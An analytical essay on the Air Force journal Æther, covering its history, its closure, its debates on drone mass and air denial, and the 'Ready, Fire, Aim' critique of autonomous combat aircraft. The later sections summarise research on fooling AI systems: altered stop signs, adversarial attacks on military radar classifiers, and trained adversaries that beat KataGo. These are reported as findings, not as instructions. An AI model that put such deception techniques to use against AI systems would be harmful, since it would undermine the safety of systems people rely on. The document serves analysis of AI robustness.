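# Æther, the US Air Force's strategic journal (2022–2025), on military AI

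## What Æther was, who read it and why it closed

*Æther: A Journal of Strategic Airpower & Spacepower* was the strategic journal of the US Department of the Air Force, which comprises the Air Force and the Space Force. Air University Press published it from spring 2022 to summer 2025. The press is part of Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education at Maxwell Air Force Base, Alabama. Serving officers, defence officials and academics wrote for the journal, mostly about nuclear deterrence, space policy, Russia's war in Ukraine and the theory of airpower. Only two of its 107 articles were mainly about artificial intelligence, but one of them took on the Air Force's plans for autonomous combat aircraft. A larger group of articles debated small drones and who should control the airspace they fly in. The weight these articles deserve depends partly on what kind of journal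 *Æther* was.

### From one journal to two

Air University's first commander, Major General Muir Fairchild, founded a professional journal, *Air University Quarterly Review*, in 1947. After several name changes, it became *Air & Space Power Journal*. Lieutenant General James Hecker recalled in his *Introduction* (2022) to Æther's first issue that by 2006 the journal had moved away from strategy and dealt mostly with operations, meaning the conduct of campaigns and missions. Stephen Lorenz, one of Hecker's predecessors as commander of Air University, responded by starting a second journal, *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Its editor, Anthony Cain, called it an "impetus to find new ways to view problems", according to *A New Intellectual Quarterly* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

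In 2022, the flagship's 75th year, Air University renamed *Strategic Studies Quarterly* to Æther and *Air & Space Power Journal* to *Air & Space Operations Review*. Hecker reasoned that readers of every rank now followed world affairs, so the service's flagship publication had to cover operations, national strategy and international security together, with the two journals as halves of one effort. Æther was therefore mostly an existing journal with a new name and a stated focus on air and space.

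Hecker also repeated the 1947 editors' hope that articles at odds with accepted policy would "stimulate discussion and provoke controversy". The Air Force Chief of Staff had funded the flagship directly, so the Air Force was paying for criticism of itself, which may have limited how far that criticism could go.

### How articles got into print

The editors considered scholarly articles of 4,000 to 6,500 words from American and foreign authors, according to Æther's page for contributors. Outside experts reviewed the submissions without pay. In *From the Editor* for Fall 2022, the editor thanked by name more than a hundred reviewers across Æther and its sister journal, and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects on which the two journals needed expert readers. The circle was fairly small, as many of the reviewers also wrote for the journal, and one of them, Kelly Grieco, sat on its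 advisory board.

After review, articles went through several rounds of editing, and the editors then grouped them into "forums" with titles such as Nuclear Policy or Modern Airpower. Some issues covered a single subject and had guest editors. A law professor from Emory University helped edit *International Space Policy* (2022), and psychologists and veterans were among the guest editors of the Fall 2023 issue on moral injury, the lasting distress of people who have taken part in or witnessed acts that violate their own moral code.

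On its home page, Æther invited readers to respond to articles in 1,000 to 2,000 words, notes included. If the editors accepted a critique, the article's author could reply, and the journal might print the two together. The editor repeated the invitation in the Summer 2023 letter and in later issues. In their letters, the editors went through each issue article by article but announced no such exchange. Readers mostly have to find disagreement in Æther by comparing articles that do not answer one another directly.

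Æther also had a lighter format, an online commentary called Perspective. Air University Press' *Perspectives Guidelines* set its length at 1,500 to 3,500 words and required one expert review, followed by a check by a public affairs office. The guidelines barred AI-generated submissions and told authors to treat any AI-written passage as a quotation.

Every issue carried a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own and had no official sanction from the Air Force or any other agency. An Æther article is therefore good evidence of what people in or near the service thought worth arguing, but not of what the Air Force had decided.

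### AI in its pages, and some terms

Counting the articles on AI requires separating AI from automation and drones, which are often discussed alongside it. Automation means carrying out steps that people fixed in advance, as when an autopilot holds a set altitude. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions in conditions that nobody spelled out for it. A drone that a soldier steers all the way to its target may have very little of either. Annett and Giordano (2025) warn in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system can exercise autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. For example, an aircraft might pick its own route but still wait for a person to release its weapons.

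Judging by the editors' letters and published abstracts, two articles meet that standard. "Ready, Fire, Aim", in the Summer 2025 issue, criticises the Air Force's turn towards tactical autonomy, a machine's ability to do a fighter pilot's work in combat without human direction. The other article, by Devon Brown, Danielle Ciesielski and Duli Chand in the 2023 *Special Edition* on space, proposes machine-learning models that would help analysts collect and sort information about threats to space infrastructure, so that decision-makers get it sooner. That edition grew out of an 18-month programme in which US Space Command listed the topics it wanted studied, offered coaching to participants and selected the top contributors.

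| Year | Issues | Articles | Mainly on AI or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 37 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The table leaves out forewords, book reviews and review essays. A looser test adds a few more articles. Christopher James, also in the special edition, wanted the Space Force to use commercial machine learning as one of several remedies for excessive secrecy; the abstract also lists changes to regulations. In the Summer 2024 issue, Alison Russell compared the rules on facial recognition in 20 countries and the European Union, but her subject was privacy and human rights, not weapons. The six articles of the Fall 2024 issue dealt with small drones and the air littoral, the low airspace between ground forces and the altitudes where fighters and bombers usually fly. A seventh appeared in the Winter 2024 issue. Including all of these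 brings the total to eleven, about a tenth of what the journal published.

The other issues covered different subjects. Summer 2022 was about great-power competition and deterrence, and Spring 2024 ranged from defence budgets to the ethics of targeted killing. In the Winter 2023 letter, the editor remarked on that year's "historic gains" in artificial intelligence, but the seven articles the letter introduced were about other topics.

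Three more terms recur throughout the debate. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed, partly autonomous jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly with crewed fighters. They are the main case of human-machine teaming, in which people share a task with partly autonomous systems and supervise or direct them. Air superiority is enough control of the air to operate there without prohibitive interference from the enemy. It falls short of total control, and the authors disagree about how much of it an air force needs, at which altitudes and for how long.

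Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. A state can threaten to punish an attack, or it can make the attack unlikely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. In the Winter 2022 issue, Jiemin Hou writes about the danger that China might strike American satellites before invading Taiwan. Hou recommends using both approaches, by denying the Chinese military the benefit of striking first and making the strategic consequences worse for Beijing.

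### Readers and influence

The best readership figures cover only the first year. *From the Editor* (2023) reports 37 long articles by 55 authors in 2022, a print distribution of over 14,000 copies for the year, and about 150,000 views and downloads worldwide over ten months. That is about 4,000 views or downloads per article and, if the print total covers all four issues, about 3,500 copies of each issue. These numbers are respectable for a specialist military journal, but they come from the journal itself and predate both of the AI articles. They also combine views and downloads, so one reader may be counted twice.

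There is less evidence about who these readers were. The journal described its audience as national and international security professionals, and subscriptions were free. The Summer 2022 issue opened with a tribute to the journal's oldest subscriber, a retired lieutenant general who had flown bombers in the Second World War and had died that February aged 107.

Senior officers wrote for the journal. The first issue had articles by the Air Force Chief of Staff, General CQ Brown Jr., and the head of US Transportation Command, General Jacqueline Van Ovost, among other serving generals. B. Chance Saltzman, who was running the Space Force by the end of the year, co-wrote the lead article of the second. General James Slife, then Vice Chief of Staff, led the Fall 2024 issue on the air littoral. These contributions show that the journal had access to the top of the service, but they are weaker evidence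 of scholarly quality, since the editor presented the leaders' pieces in the first issue as "commentaries and perspectives" and promised scholarly contributions for later ones. ProQuest, Gale, EBSCO, JSTOR and the Pentagon's own technical library all listed Æther, which made its articles easy to find but doesn't show that anyone acted on them.

Influence would show up as citations in doctrine, congressional hearings, think-tank reports or other scholars' work. The editors' letters include no citation counts, and it is an open question whether the two AI articles were cited in any of these places, so calling their influence either low or high would be a guess.

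The published version of "Ready, Fire, Aim" could not have influenced Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, the Air Force's own guidance on AI, because the article came out in summer 2025. The note existed by April, when Air University released a two-minute video about it, listed among Strategic Studies Quarterly's *SSQ Issues and Answers*. The video's summary covers human-machine teaming, collaborative combat aircraft, and the risks of biased data and cyberattack.

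### Why it closed

Æther's last issue was Summer 2025 (volume 4, number 1). Air University Press now lists the journal's dates as 2022 to 2025 in its *AU Press Journal Archives*. The press's *Publication Notice* says that it has discontinued Æther and directs new submissions elsewhere. In July 2026, Æther's home page still showed the contents of the Summer 2025 issue.

The journal had been shrinking before then. The Center for Research Libraries lists *Æther* as a quarterly, but only one issue came out in 2025. The first issue had fifteen articles, and the last two had five and six. A retired Air Force officer who had edited *Air & Space Power Journal* from 2011 to 2015 took over as editor in chief with the Winter 2024 issue and wrote of looking forward to the years ahead.

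The official explanation came in 2026, when the press relaunched *Air & Space Power Journal* and folded both Æther and *Air & Space Operations Review* into it. In the relaunched journal's *From the Editor* (2026), the editor described the previous year as one of "opportunities disguised as challenges" and wrote that continuing federal manpower cuts and the departure of colleagues who had retired or moved on had made it necessary to consolidate the journals. The press had also rethought its business model and sharpened its focus on "lethality" and the needs of the "warfighter".

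The staffing explanation is believable. On the masthead of *Air & Space Power Journal*, the line for the director of Air University Press is blank, and the new journal appears only three times a year, online, with limited print editions. The press did not single Æther out, since its archive page also describes the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs* and the *Journal of the Americas* in the past tense. The editor's letter does not connect the closure with anything Æther had printed. But the merger puts strategy and operations back in one publication, an arrangement Lorenz had abandoned in 2006 because operations were crowding out strategy.

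The debate over uncrewed aircraft continued in the new journal, with some of the same participants. The relaunch issue opened with articles by two men who had written for Æther. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, defended the traditional view that air superiority is indispensable to victory. Peter Layton then argued that air forces could not keep up production of crewed aircraft in a major war and must bring in uncrewed systems quickly.

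## The case for uncrewed aircraft in large numbers and dispersed command

In Æther's first issue, David Deptula called for radical change in command, though he defends tradition in the relaunched journal. He thought the Air Force ran its wars from a few large headquarters that an enemy could now destroy. Two years later, other authors made a similar argument about aircraft. They thought crewed jets had become too few and too expensive to lose, so the service needed very large numbers of cheap uncrewed ones.

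These articles contain three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which even the critics accept, is that drones matter in modern war. The second is that large numbers of cheap drones can do the work of a few excellent aircraft, and the third is that the drones must be autonomous. An author can accept the second claim and still expect a person to steer every drone.

### Dispersing command

The Air Force directs its campaigns from air operations centres, where hundreds of staff turn a commander's strategy into plans and orders for aircraft. In *A New Battle Command Architecture for Joint All-Domain Operations* (2022), Deptula argued that these centres had become too vulnerable to depend on. For about thirty years, no opponent had seriously contested American command of air operations. Now long-range missiles could hit the buildings, hackers could disrupt the work inside, and a strong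 opponent could cut the satellite links.

The Pentagon already had a long-term plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), to connect the sensors and weapons of every service in one network. Deptula supported it but expected it to take years, perhaps decades, so he listed steps that the Air Force could take at once. It could harden the centres, move some of their functions out to the units, and divide the planning among several sites that share the results. It could also agree in advance on rules that pass authority down to combat units as their communications fail. Such rules would address the obvious weakness of a networked force, its exposure to attacks on the network.

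Deptula wants data to move automatically between aircraft and headquarters, much as mobile phones connect to a network, and he wants aircraft to process their own sensor data and send on only what somebody needs. People would still make the decisions, but at lower levels of command. He never mentions AI, and he says the change requires no technological breakthrough. *JADC2 Culture at the Operational Level of War* (2023), an article in Æther's sister journal, comes closer to machine-aided command. It describes algorithms that match each target to the best available weapon, whichever service or partner nation owns it.

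In the first issue, Lieutenant General S. Clinton Hinote's "After Defeat: A Time to Rebuild" gives a different reason for urgency by imagining that the United States has just lost a campaign. Manea (2025), in *Interview with Clinton Hinote*, describes him as the senior officer responsible for Air Force Futures, the office that used wargames to work out what forces the service would need. The abstract published by Air University includes the line "We did not lose forever". According to Æther's editor, Hinote's remedies were to deter through air and space defence, rebuild key alliances and rebuild the "aerospace nation". Neither the abstract nor the editor's summary gives AI a role in the defeat or the recovery. The scenario shows what a senior planner feared, but it is not evidence that drones would have prevented such a defeat.

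Heather Venable objected in the same issue that calls for rapid change tend to favour technology over ideas. According to the editor, she asked whether the service should innovate at all without a sound strategy. Her objection applies poorly to Deptula's article, since he mostly wanted a different organisation using existing technology.

### Contesting the low airspace

The argument for large numbers of uncrewed aircraft took shape in Æther's Fall 2024 issue on the air littoral, *Rethinking Airpower in the 21st Century*. Its guest editors were Kelly Grieco, a researcher at the Stimson Center think tank, and Maximilian Bremer, an Air Force colonel, who had coined the term together in an Army journal in 2021. Jennifer Kavanagh puts the air littoral's ceiling at 10,000 feet, while David Giffen reports that the Army would probably set it nearer 5,000.

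Grieco and Bremer argue that winning control of the higher altitudes, which they call the "blue skies", has never quite guaranteed control of the air down to the ground, though Air Force planners have long assumed it does. In the 1991 Gulf War the American commander declared air supremacy on the tenth day, yet anti-aircraft guns and short-range missiles accounted for 71 per cent of the coalition's aircraft losses. Over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, American jets had sole control of the higher altitudes, but Islamic State still bombed Iraqi soldiers from quadcopters and nearly halted the ground operation.

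Cheap drones make the problem worse, in their view, because they let a force stay in the air. In the race for Tunis in 1942, Allied aircraft flew nearly twice as many sorties as the enemy but could rarely remain over the battlefield for more than ten minutes. German dive-bombers waited at nearby airfields until the Allied aircraft left. A small drone cannot stay up for long either, but an air force with thousands of them can keep sending replacements. The United States also cannot expect to keep this technology to itself, as it largely did with stealth for almost three decades. The Houthis in Yemen already build drones from commercial engines and 3D-printed parts.

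Grieco and Bremer recommend "air denial", which means preventing the enemy from using the air freely without necessarily controlling it yourself. They take the idea from Julian Corbett, a British naval theorist who thought that command of the sea was normally in dispute. They reason that because the United States wants to preserve existing borders in Europe and Asia, China or Russia would have to attack. The invader would need air superiority, while the defender would only have to prevent it. They cite a study that found modern amphibious operations without air superiority succeeded only 14 per cent of the time.

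In their layered defence, fighters, jamming and long-range missiles cover the approaches at high altitude, while thousands of guns, shoulder-fired missiles and drones defend the air below. A Chinese fleet would either run down its stock of missiles by shooting at every drone or leave its ships exposed by ignoring them. Grieco and Bremer accept that a single small drone is unlikely even to damage a ship, but they expect many drones, attacking from several directions, to disable its sensors and communications.

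The 14 per cent figure is good evidence that an invader needs air superiority, but weaker evidence that small drones can deny it, since the proposed defence also relies on conventional missiles. Drones also cost more when they must fly farther. Grieco and Bremer point to a 2023 proposal from the head of Air Force Futures, Hinote's post, for drones at about $500,000 each to watch shipping in the Taiwan Strait. That is far more than the few thousand dollars they cite as the price of some Houthi attack drones.

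Their best-known comparison also comes from the Houthi drones, which the US Navy was shooting down with missiles that cost $2.1 million each. When Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the defence reportedly cost at least ten times as much as the attack, but it succeeded almost completely. Spending $2 million to save a warship is worthwhile as long as the missiles last, so stockpiles and production rates matter more than the price of each shot.

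### Producing enough of them

Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, writes about drone production in Æther's air littoral issue. Ukraine's forces reported using up to 50,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. She thinks a war with China could require hundreds of thousands of small drones, loitering munitions (weapons that circle before striking) and counter-drone systems. American industry cannot supply them. Chinese companies hold 90 per cent of the US commercial drone market, and the Pentagon is not allowed to buy Chinese drones or parts.

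American products are also expensive. The Switchblade 600, the first weapon the Pentagon bought under its Replicator programme for fielding uncrewed systems quickly, costs $60,000 to $80,000. Kavanagh calculates that Replicator's initial $1 billion would buy only 12,000 to 17,000 of them. At those prices, 300,000 would cost $18 billion to $24 billion.

The designs must keep changing as well. A Ukrainian deputy minister said of the contest between drones and jammers, "What is flying today won't be able to fly tomorrow." American manufacturers told reporters that they could rewrite their software to overcome jamming, but Pentagon reviews held up the updates. Kavanagh says a review can take weeks or months, so she wants the Air Force to put its own programmers in forward units, where they could change a drone's software during the fighting.

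Congress normally funds particular products. Kavanagh's main proposal is that it fund capabilities instead, such as small drones or defence against them, and that the Pentagon move the money between products as the threat changes.

She draws on two precedents. In 2005 commanders in Iraq needed vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon set minimal requirements, hired nine suppliers and tested the vehicles during production. The first came off the line within 24 months, and troops had almost 7,000 a little over a year later. But the contracts did not reward further improvement, and the military ended up with more vehicles than it could use. The second precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, from which she takes the idea of paying for several competing designs at once and starting manufacture before tests end.

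Kavanagh supports the move to large numbers of drones, but her evidence also shows that they are not equally cheap for every buyer, since the Pentagon cannot use the inexpensive Chinese-made drones available to Ukrainian units. She also expects missiles, bombers and fighters to matter much more in East Asia than they have in Ukraine, so in her view drones would add to those forces without replacing them.

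### Who should control the low airspace

General Slife argued in Æther that anything operating in the air counts as airpower, including small drones. He did not assign the low airspace to a single service, and imagined an Army commander launching a drone swarm that uses Air Force data links to strike distant targets. Giffen, who works at the Army's aviation centre, wanted the Army to lead in defining the problem because ground troops would suffer most from it. In the editor's letter, this became a stronger call for Army "ownership".

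Michael Kreuzer, an Air Force intelligence officer, warned that abandoning the low airspace would strengthen those who want to abolish the service. He also gave the issue's most direct answer on air superiority, calling it highly desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient for victory. He accepted, however, that conventional offensives probably require it.

In the Winter issue, Æther (2024), Kevin Jackson and Matthew Arrol urged the services to put aside their rivalries over the low airspace. Alessandro Podestà also used the Gulf War as a case study in that issue, and argued that Western air forces needed a "paradigm shift" in how they thought about mass, surprise and new technology.

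Stephen Redmond and Ryan Enlow seem to have taken a middle position in the last issue. Their title, "A Revived Commitment to Control of the Air", keeps the traditional aim. The editor, in Æther (2025), presented the article as a "nuanced view" of how to integrate emerging capabilities so that the United States could still provide airpower anywhere. An air force can adopt uncrewed aircraft, including collaborative ones, for that purpose, so supporting them does not commit anyone to air denial.

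By then the Army's position was growing stronger. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed it to achieve "air-littoral dominance". Deptula criticised the phrase a year later because the services had never agreed on what it meant.

### Can numbers replace quality?

In Air & Space Power Journal (2026), Peter Layton argues for mixed forces by comparing wartime losses with aircraft production. An air force that loses 2 per cent of its aircraft a day shrinks to half its size in 35 days. To stay at full strength, a force of 100 would need about 60 new aircraft a month. The F-35 line, currently the fastest for crewed combat aircraft, produces 13 a month. New factories would come too late, since in the Second World War they took an average of 31 months to reach full production.

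Other weapons are much quicker to build. According to Layton, in late 2024 Russia was making about two combat aircraft a month, compared with 100 cruise missiles, 500 Shahed attack drones and more than 300,000 FPV drones. He concludes that air forces should combine crewed aircraft with rockets, missiles and drones, which factories can replace about as fast as a major war uses them up.

Layton anticipates the objection that an aircraft can fly again and a missile cannot. He answers that production rates make up the difference, but his own numbers leave room for doubt. An aircraft that runs a 2 per cent risk each day lasts 50 days on average. If it flies once a day and drops three bombs each time, roughly Israel's rate over Iran in 2025, it delivers 150 bombs before the enemy destroys it. Two new aircraft a month would thus add about 300 bombs, which is fewer than 500 Shaheds but of the same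 order. This rough estimate assumes that commanders will keep accepting the losses. Layton's better evidence is that both Russia and Ukraine stopped accepting them after heavy losses in early 2022, when they held back their crewed aircraft and turned to missiles and drones.

Deptula draws the opposite lesson from Ukraine. He sees its drones as improvisation by a country that lacked artillery and modern jets, and he points out that Ukraine kept asking for F-16s. He argues that small drones crowd the air only near the front line, which exists because neither side won control of the air. He also objects to the word "drone". Slife and Kreuzer both opened their articles with the January 2024 attack in Jordan that killed three American soldiers, and treated it as the first such loss from the air in almost 70 years. Deptula replies that the weapon was a cruise missile and that nobody had assigned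 air defences to the base.

His main example is Israel's twelve-day campaign against Iran in June 2025. Israeli aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties and attacked 900 targets without losing a crewed aircraft. Deptula gives most of the credit to stealthy F-35s, which opened the way for older jets, but he also reports that fighters carried out 370 of the strikes and uncrewed aircraft carried out the rest. Layton credits a mixed force, in which F-35s and drones located Iranian radars, and ballistic missiles and short-range drones attacked them. Both accounts support combining crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The campaign is weaker evidence about a war with China, which has one of the world's largest arsenals of long-range air defence missiles.

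Deptula is more persuasive about the limits of air denial. It may stop an invasion, but it does not put aircraft over the enemy's factories and launch sites, and he insists that China must have no sanctuary. Grieco and Bremer think stopping the invasion is enough. Much of their disagreement with Deptula about drones is therefore about what the United States would be trying to achieve.

The Mitchell Institute, where Deptula is dean, has since tested different fleets in a wargame against China. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reported in 2026 that the institute found one fleet too dependent on shorter-range aircraft and on long chains of sensors and links that China could break. The institute recommended buying more B-21 stealth bombers and F-47 fighters, which can find and strike targets with less outside help. The result challenges the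 idea that numbers can make up for range and stealth. However, the institute had already taken a side, and a wargame reflects its designers' assumptions.

### Which arguments depend on autonomy

Most of these arguments do not depend on drones being autonomous. Deptula's dispersed headquarters would work with crewed aircraft, and Layton's argument about production applies to rockets as well as drones. Kavanagh hopes that AI will one day let drones adapt to jamming without waiting for an update, but she does not count on it, and programmers would adapt them in the meantime. Slife looks forward to large numbers of "affordable, automated platforms", but he also suggests training every member of the Air Force to use small drones.

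Part of Grieco and Bremer's case depends on autonomy. Human pilots steering FPV drones have made it extremely dangerous to move near the front in Ukraine, so denial on land can work without autonomy. Over the Taiwan Strait, thousands of drones would have to rotate across long distances and coordinate their attacks on ships. If each drone needed its own pilot, the defender would need thousands of pilots and as many radio links that could be jammed. Grieco and Bremer expect "autonomous swarms" to arrive soon and people to direct many machines at once. Their evidence for this is much weaker than for the rest of their argument. They cite a single Chinese test from 2023, in which a swarm restored its links after jamming and destroyed a target without human help.

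Some of the traditionalists depend most heavily on autonomy. A 2024 Mitchell Institute report, which Grieco and Bremer quote as an example of old thinking, proposed pairing advanced fighters with collaborative combat aircraft and credited "advances in autonomy" with making this possible. Unlike a soldier in a trench, who can give one small drone full attention, a fighter pilot in combat cannot also steer several other jets by hand, so those jets must do much of the flying and fighting themselves.

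## The case against relying on autonomous combat aircraft

*Ready, Fire, Aim*, an article by Browne, Harp and colleagues in Æther's last issue, argues that collaborative combat aircraft will not be capable of that flying and fighting any time soon. It also argues that the Air Force was planning for the 2030s as though they would be.

All four authors were serving officers. S. Tucker Browne worked in the Air Force's acquisition office, D. Isaiah Harp taught at the Air Force Academy, Brent Maggard was chief pilot for developmental tests of the F-22 fighter, and Michael Byrnes commanded a support squadron at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Between them they had flown stealth fighters and remotely piloted aircraft. They know firsthand the work software would have to take over, but fighter pilots also have a professional stake in whether it does.

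They present the attraction of tactical autonomy fairly. A cheap, uncrewed aircraft can take risks that a commander would not ask of a pilot. Once one machine has a skill, the Air Force can copy it to all the others instead of training each pilot for years, and the software might find tactics that no human has thought of. If the service were on a credible path to such aircraft, they would want it to commit fully. Budget requests showed spending on autonomous combat aircraft rising steeply from 2026 to 2029, and the Air Force planned to buy about 1,000 of them. But in their view, the Air Force had not dealt with the problems of perception, training data and how easily an enemy can deceive AI.

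### Perception

Fighter pilots have to build a picture of the battle from conflicting sources. Their displays may show friendly aircraft as enemies, or aircraft where there are none, and the enemy tries to add to the confusion. Browne and colleagues think experienced pilots cope because they can tell when they don't understand a situation, and then look for more information or act to reduce the risk. Browne and colleagues see no sign of this ability in AI systems. Sending more aircraft would not help much if none of them could work out what was happening, just as adding cameras is not enough to make a driverless car better.

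Some of the evidence against relying on autonomous combat aircraft comes from cars. In one fatal crash, Tesla's Autopilot did not consistently detect a lorry across the car's path. A person could have seen the lorry for five seconds before the collision, but the car neither braked nor steered. Autopilot assists a driver who is supposed to be watching, so the crash is weaker evidence about systems built to drive alone.

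The best-known American tests of AI fighter pilots did not test perception. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, software flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights and beat an experienced pilot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, which a team at Lockheed Martin built. This software won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. To do damage, it had to keep its nose pointed almost exactly at the opponent from 500 to 3,000 feet away, and it could adjust its controls 50 times per simulated second. The simulator supplied the opponent's position, velocity and orientation without sensor noise, so the software never had to find the other aircraft or decide whose it was.

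The trials showed that software could outmanoeuvre a skilled pilot when it had that pilot's exact position. Pope and colleagues explain that DARPA started with dogfights because pilots must master these manoeuvres before attempting harder missions such as escorting other aircraft. The criticism applies less to the trials than to anyone who cites them as proof that AI can fight in the air.

DARPA's follow-on programme used a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in it in May 2024 and said that the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. According to Browne and colleagues, the software needed a continuous, high-quality feed of information from the opposing aircraft, which no enemy would provide. The software also could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the dogfight, end it safely or land.

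The testers had switched the AI on for only limited parts of the flight, but an Air Force press release claimed that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot had touched the controls at any point. While researching their article, the four officers asked the public affairs office about the overstatement, and the office corrected the release. They cite a copy archived on 27 November 2024, more than six months after the flight, that still had the original wording. The episode is minor, but it supports their wider complaint that the service's public claims about autonomy had gone beyond what its technical experts knew.

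### Training data

Software that must interpret conflicting signals needs many examples of them, and air combat provides very few. The last two documented cases of American pilots shooting down crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Much of the military's combat data is classified, fragmented, unlabelled or out of date. Large exercises such as Red Flag are too structured and too infrequent to fill the gap. Human trainees need fewer examples because instructors teach them how to handle new situations instead of trying to show them everything they might meet.

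Browne and colleagues doubt that simulation can be an accurate enough substitute, since a simulator would have to reproduce how radar waves interact with materials, how readings from several sensors combine and how datalinks behave. Engineers can vary the simulated conditions at random, but only within the range they have thought of, and an enemy will try to act outside it. AlphaDogfight is a partial counterexample, as its software learned to beat human pilots in a simulator. That worked because engineers understand well how an F-16 flies, but they know much less about an enemy's sensors, jamming and tactics, which are secret and change during a war.

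The article's main example of distribution shift is a system for detecting breast cancer that was 93 per cent accurate at first and 70 per cent accurate at a new hospital. The figures match those in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test datasets by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, which gives 93.2 and 70.3 per cent for a model that looked for tumours in small images of lymph node tissue. However, the four officers write that the researchers had kept every anticipated factor unchanged, and they blame the drop on unexpected ones such as lighting. Koh and colleagues had in fact set out to measure differences between hospitals, and expected the main one to be how laboratories stain their slides. They also chose datasets where performance dropped sharply and left out others where it held up, so the result does not show how common such failures are.

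Researchers had largely closed this gap before the article appeared. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) reports 96.5 per cent accuracy on the same dataset's new-hospital test. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) took eight large models already trained on other images, trained a simple classifier on top of each with images from one hospital, and tested it on images from another, for every pairing of five hospitals. The score was the probability of ranking a random tumour image above a random healthy one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' averages ranged from 88.5 to 99.6 per cent, with the lowest from CLIP, a general image model with no special training in pathology. Even that result is hard to reconcile with a remark that Browne and colleagues quote approvingly, that AI researchers have made "almost no progress" in applying knowledge from one domain to another.

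The improvement seems to depend on that earlier learning. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on data from three hospitals, whose accuracy fell from about 97 per cent to 79 and 67 per cent at two others. By contrast, some of Koyun's specialised models had learned from as many as 3.1 million slides. The medical work shows that distribution shift can be overcome with a large collection of examples, but the Air Force has no comparable collection of air battles.

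*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that even large models, all ten of those tested, strongly reflected which medical centre an image came from, and traced errors in classifying cancers to this. Koyun also tested classifiers on tasks they had not been trained for, such as telling apart two kinds of bowel polyp after training on lymph node tumours. They did little better than guessing, and in 28 of 32 cases more training data made their stated confidence less reliable. This was a severe test, since training on tumours would not be expected to teach a classifier about polyps. But an enemy with a new aircraft or tactic might change the task in a similar way, and a system that becomes more confident as it goes wrong would be dangerous.

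### Deliberate deception

Browne and colleagues also argue that poor perception and scarce data would leave a system unable to recognise an adversarial attack. They cite a DARPA surveillance system that Marines defeated by hiding in a cardboard box, turning somersaults and pretending to be trees. They also cite experiments on road signs, radar images and the board game Go, but their account of each differs somewhat from the research.

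They describe the road-sign experiment as an attack on autonomous driving systems. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that a classifier misread an altered stop sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames taken from a moving vehicle. The classifier only identified signs and did not control a vehicle. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), concludes that such signs did not fool standard detectors, which have to find a sign within a whole scene. The word "currently" is an important qualification, but the exchange shows that an attack on one type of software may fail against another.

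The radar experiment is closer to war. It attacked software that identifies military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds up from many echoes. The officers date the research to 2024 and report that the attack caused misclassification up to 64 per cent of the time. The paper they cite, *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, dates from 2022, and its figure of 64.6 per cent is an average over eight models, so some did worse. The vulnerability also varied widely between types of vehicle. The researchers worked at China's National University of Defense Technology, which makes the threat less hypothetical, although they altered stored images and not the signals reaching a radar in flight. *MAS-PD* (2025) reports an average success rate of about 69 per cent against a newer kind of neural network, so changing the type of model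 has not removed the weakness.

The article wrongly credits amateur players with beating KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, in more than 97 per cent of games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the winner was a program they had trained specifically to exploit KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The program was otherwise bad at Go, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice in games recorded online in *Human games*.

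The mix-up probably involves Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers. Pelrine studied the program's games, copied its strategy without a computer's help and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called Pelrine a "strong amateur" and reported 14 wins in 15 games.

The Go result also conflicts with the article's account of how the problems are connected. KataGo had complete information about the board and could generate unlimited training data by playing itself, so neither poor perception nor a shortage of data explains its defeats. For most of a game it went on to lose, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. Browne and colleagues think such overconfidence stems from flawed perception and limited data. If it can arise without them, better sensors and more data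 would not be enough to protect an autonomous aircraft, which is a stronger objection than theirs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences for KataGo, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents overcame all three. One of these opponents won 81 per cent of its games, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program.

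An enemy air force would have more difficulty than these researchers, who could run KataGo as often as they liked while training against it. The software in a combat aircraft would be secret unless somebody stole it or recovered it from a wreck. Wang and colleagues' program won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs that it had not trained against. Secrecy would not be a complete defence, however, because Pelrine used the same idea to beat one of those two programs.

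### Are these "core limitations"?

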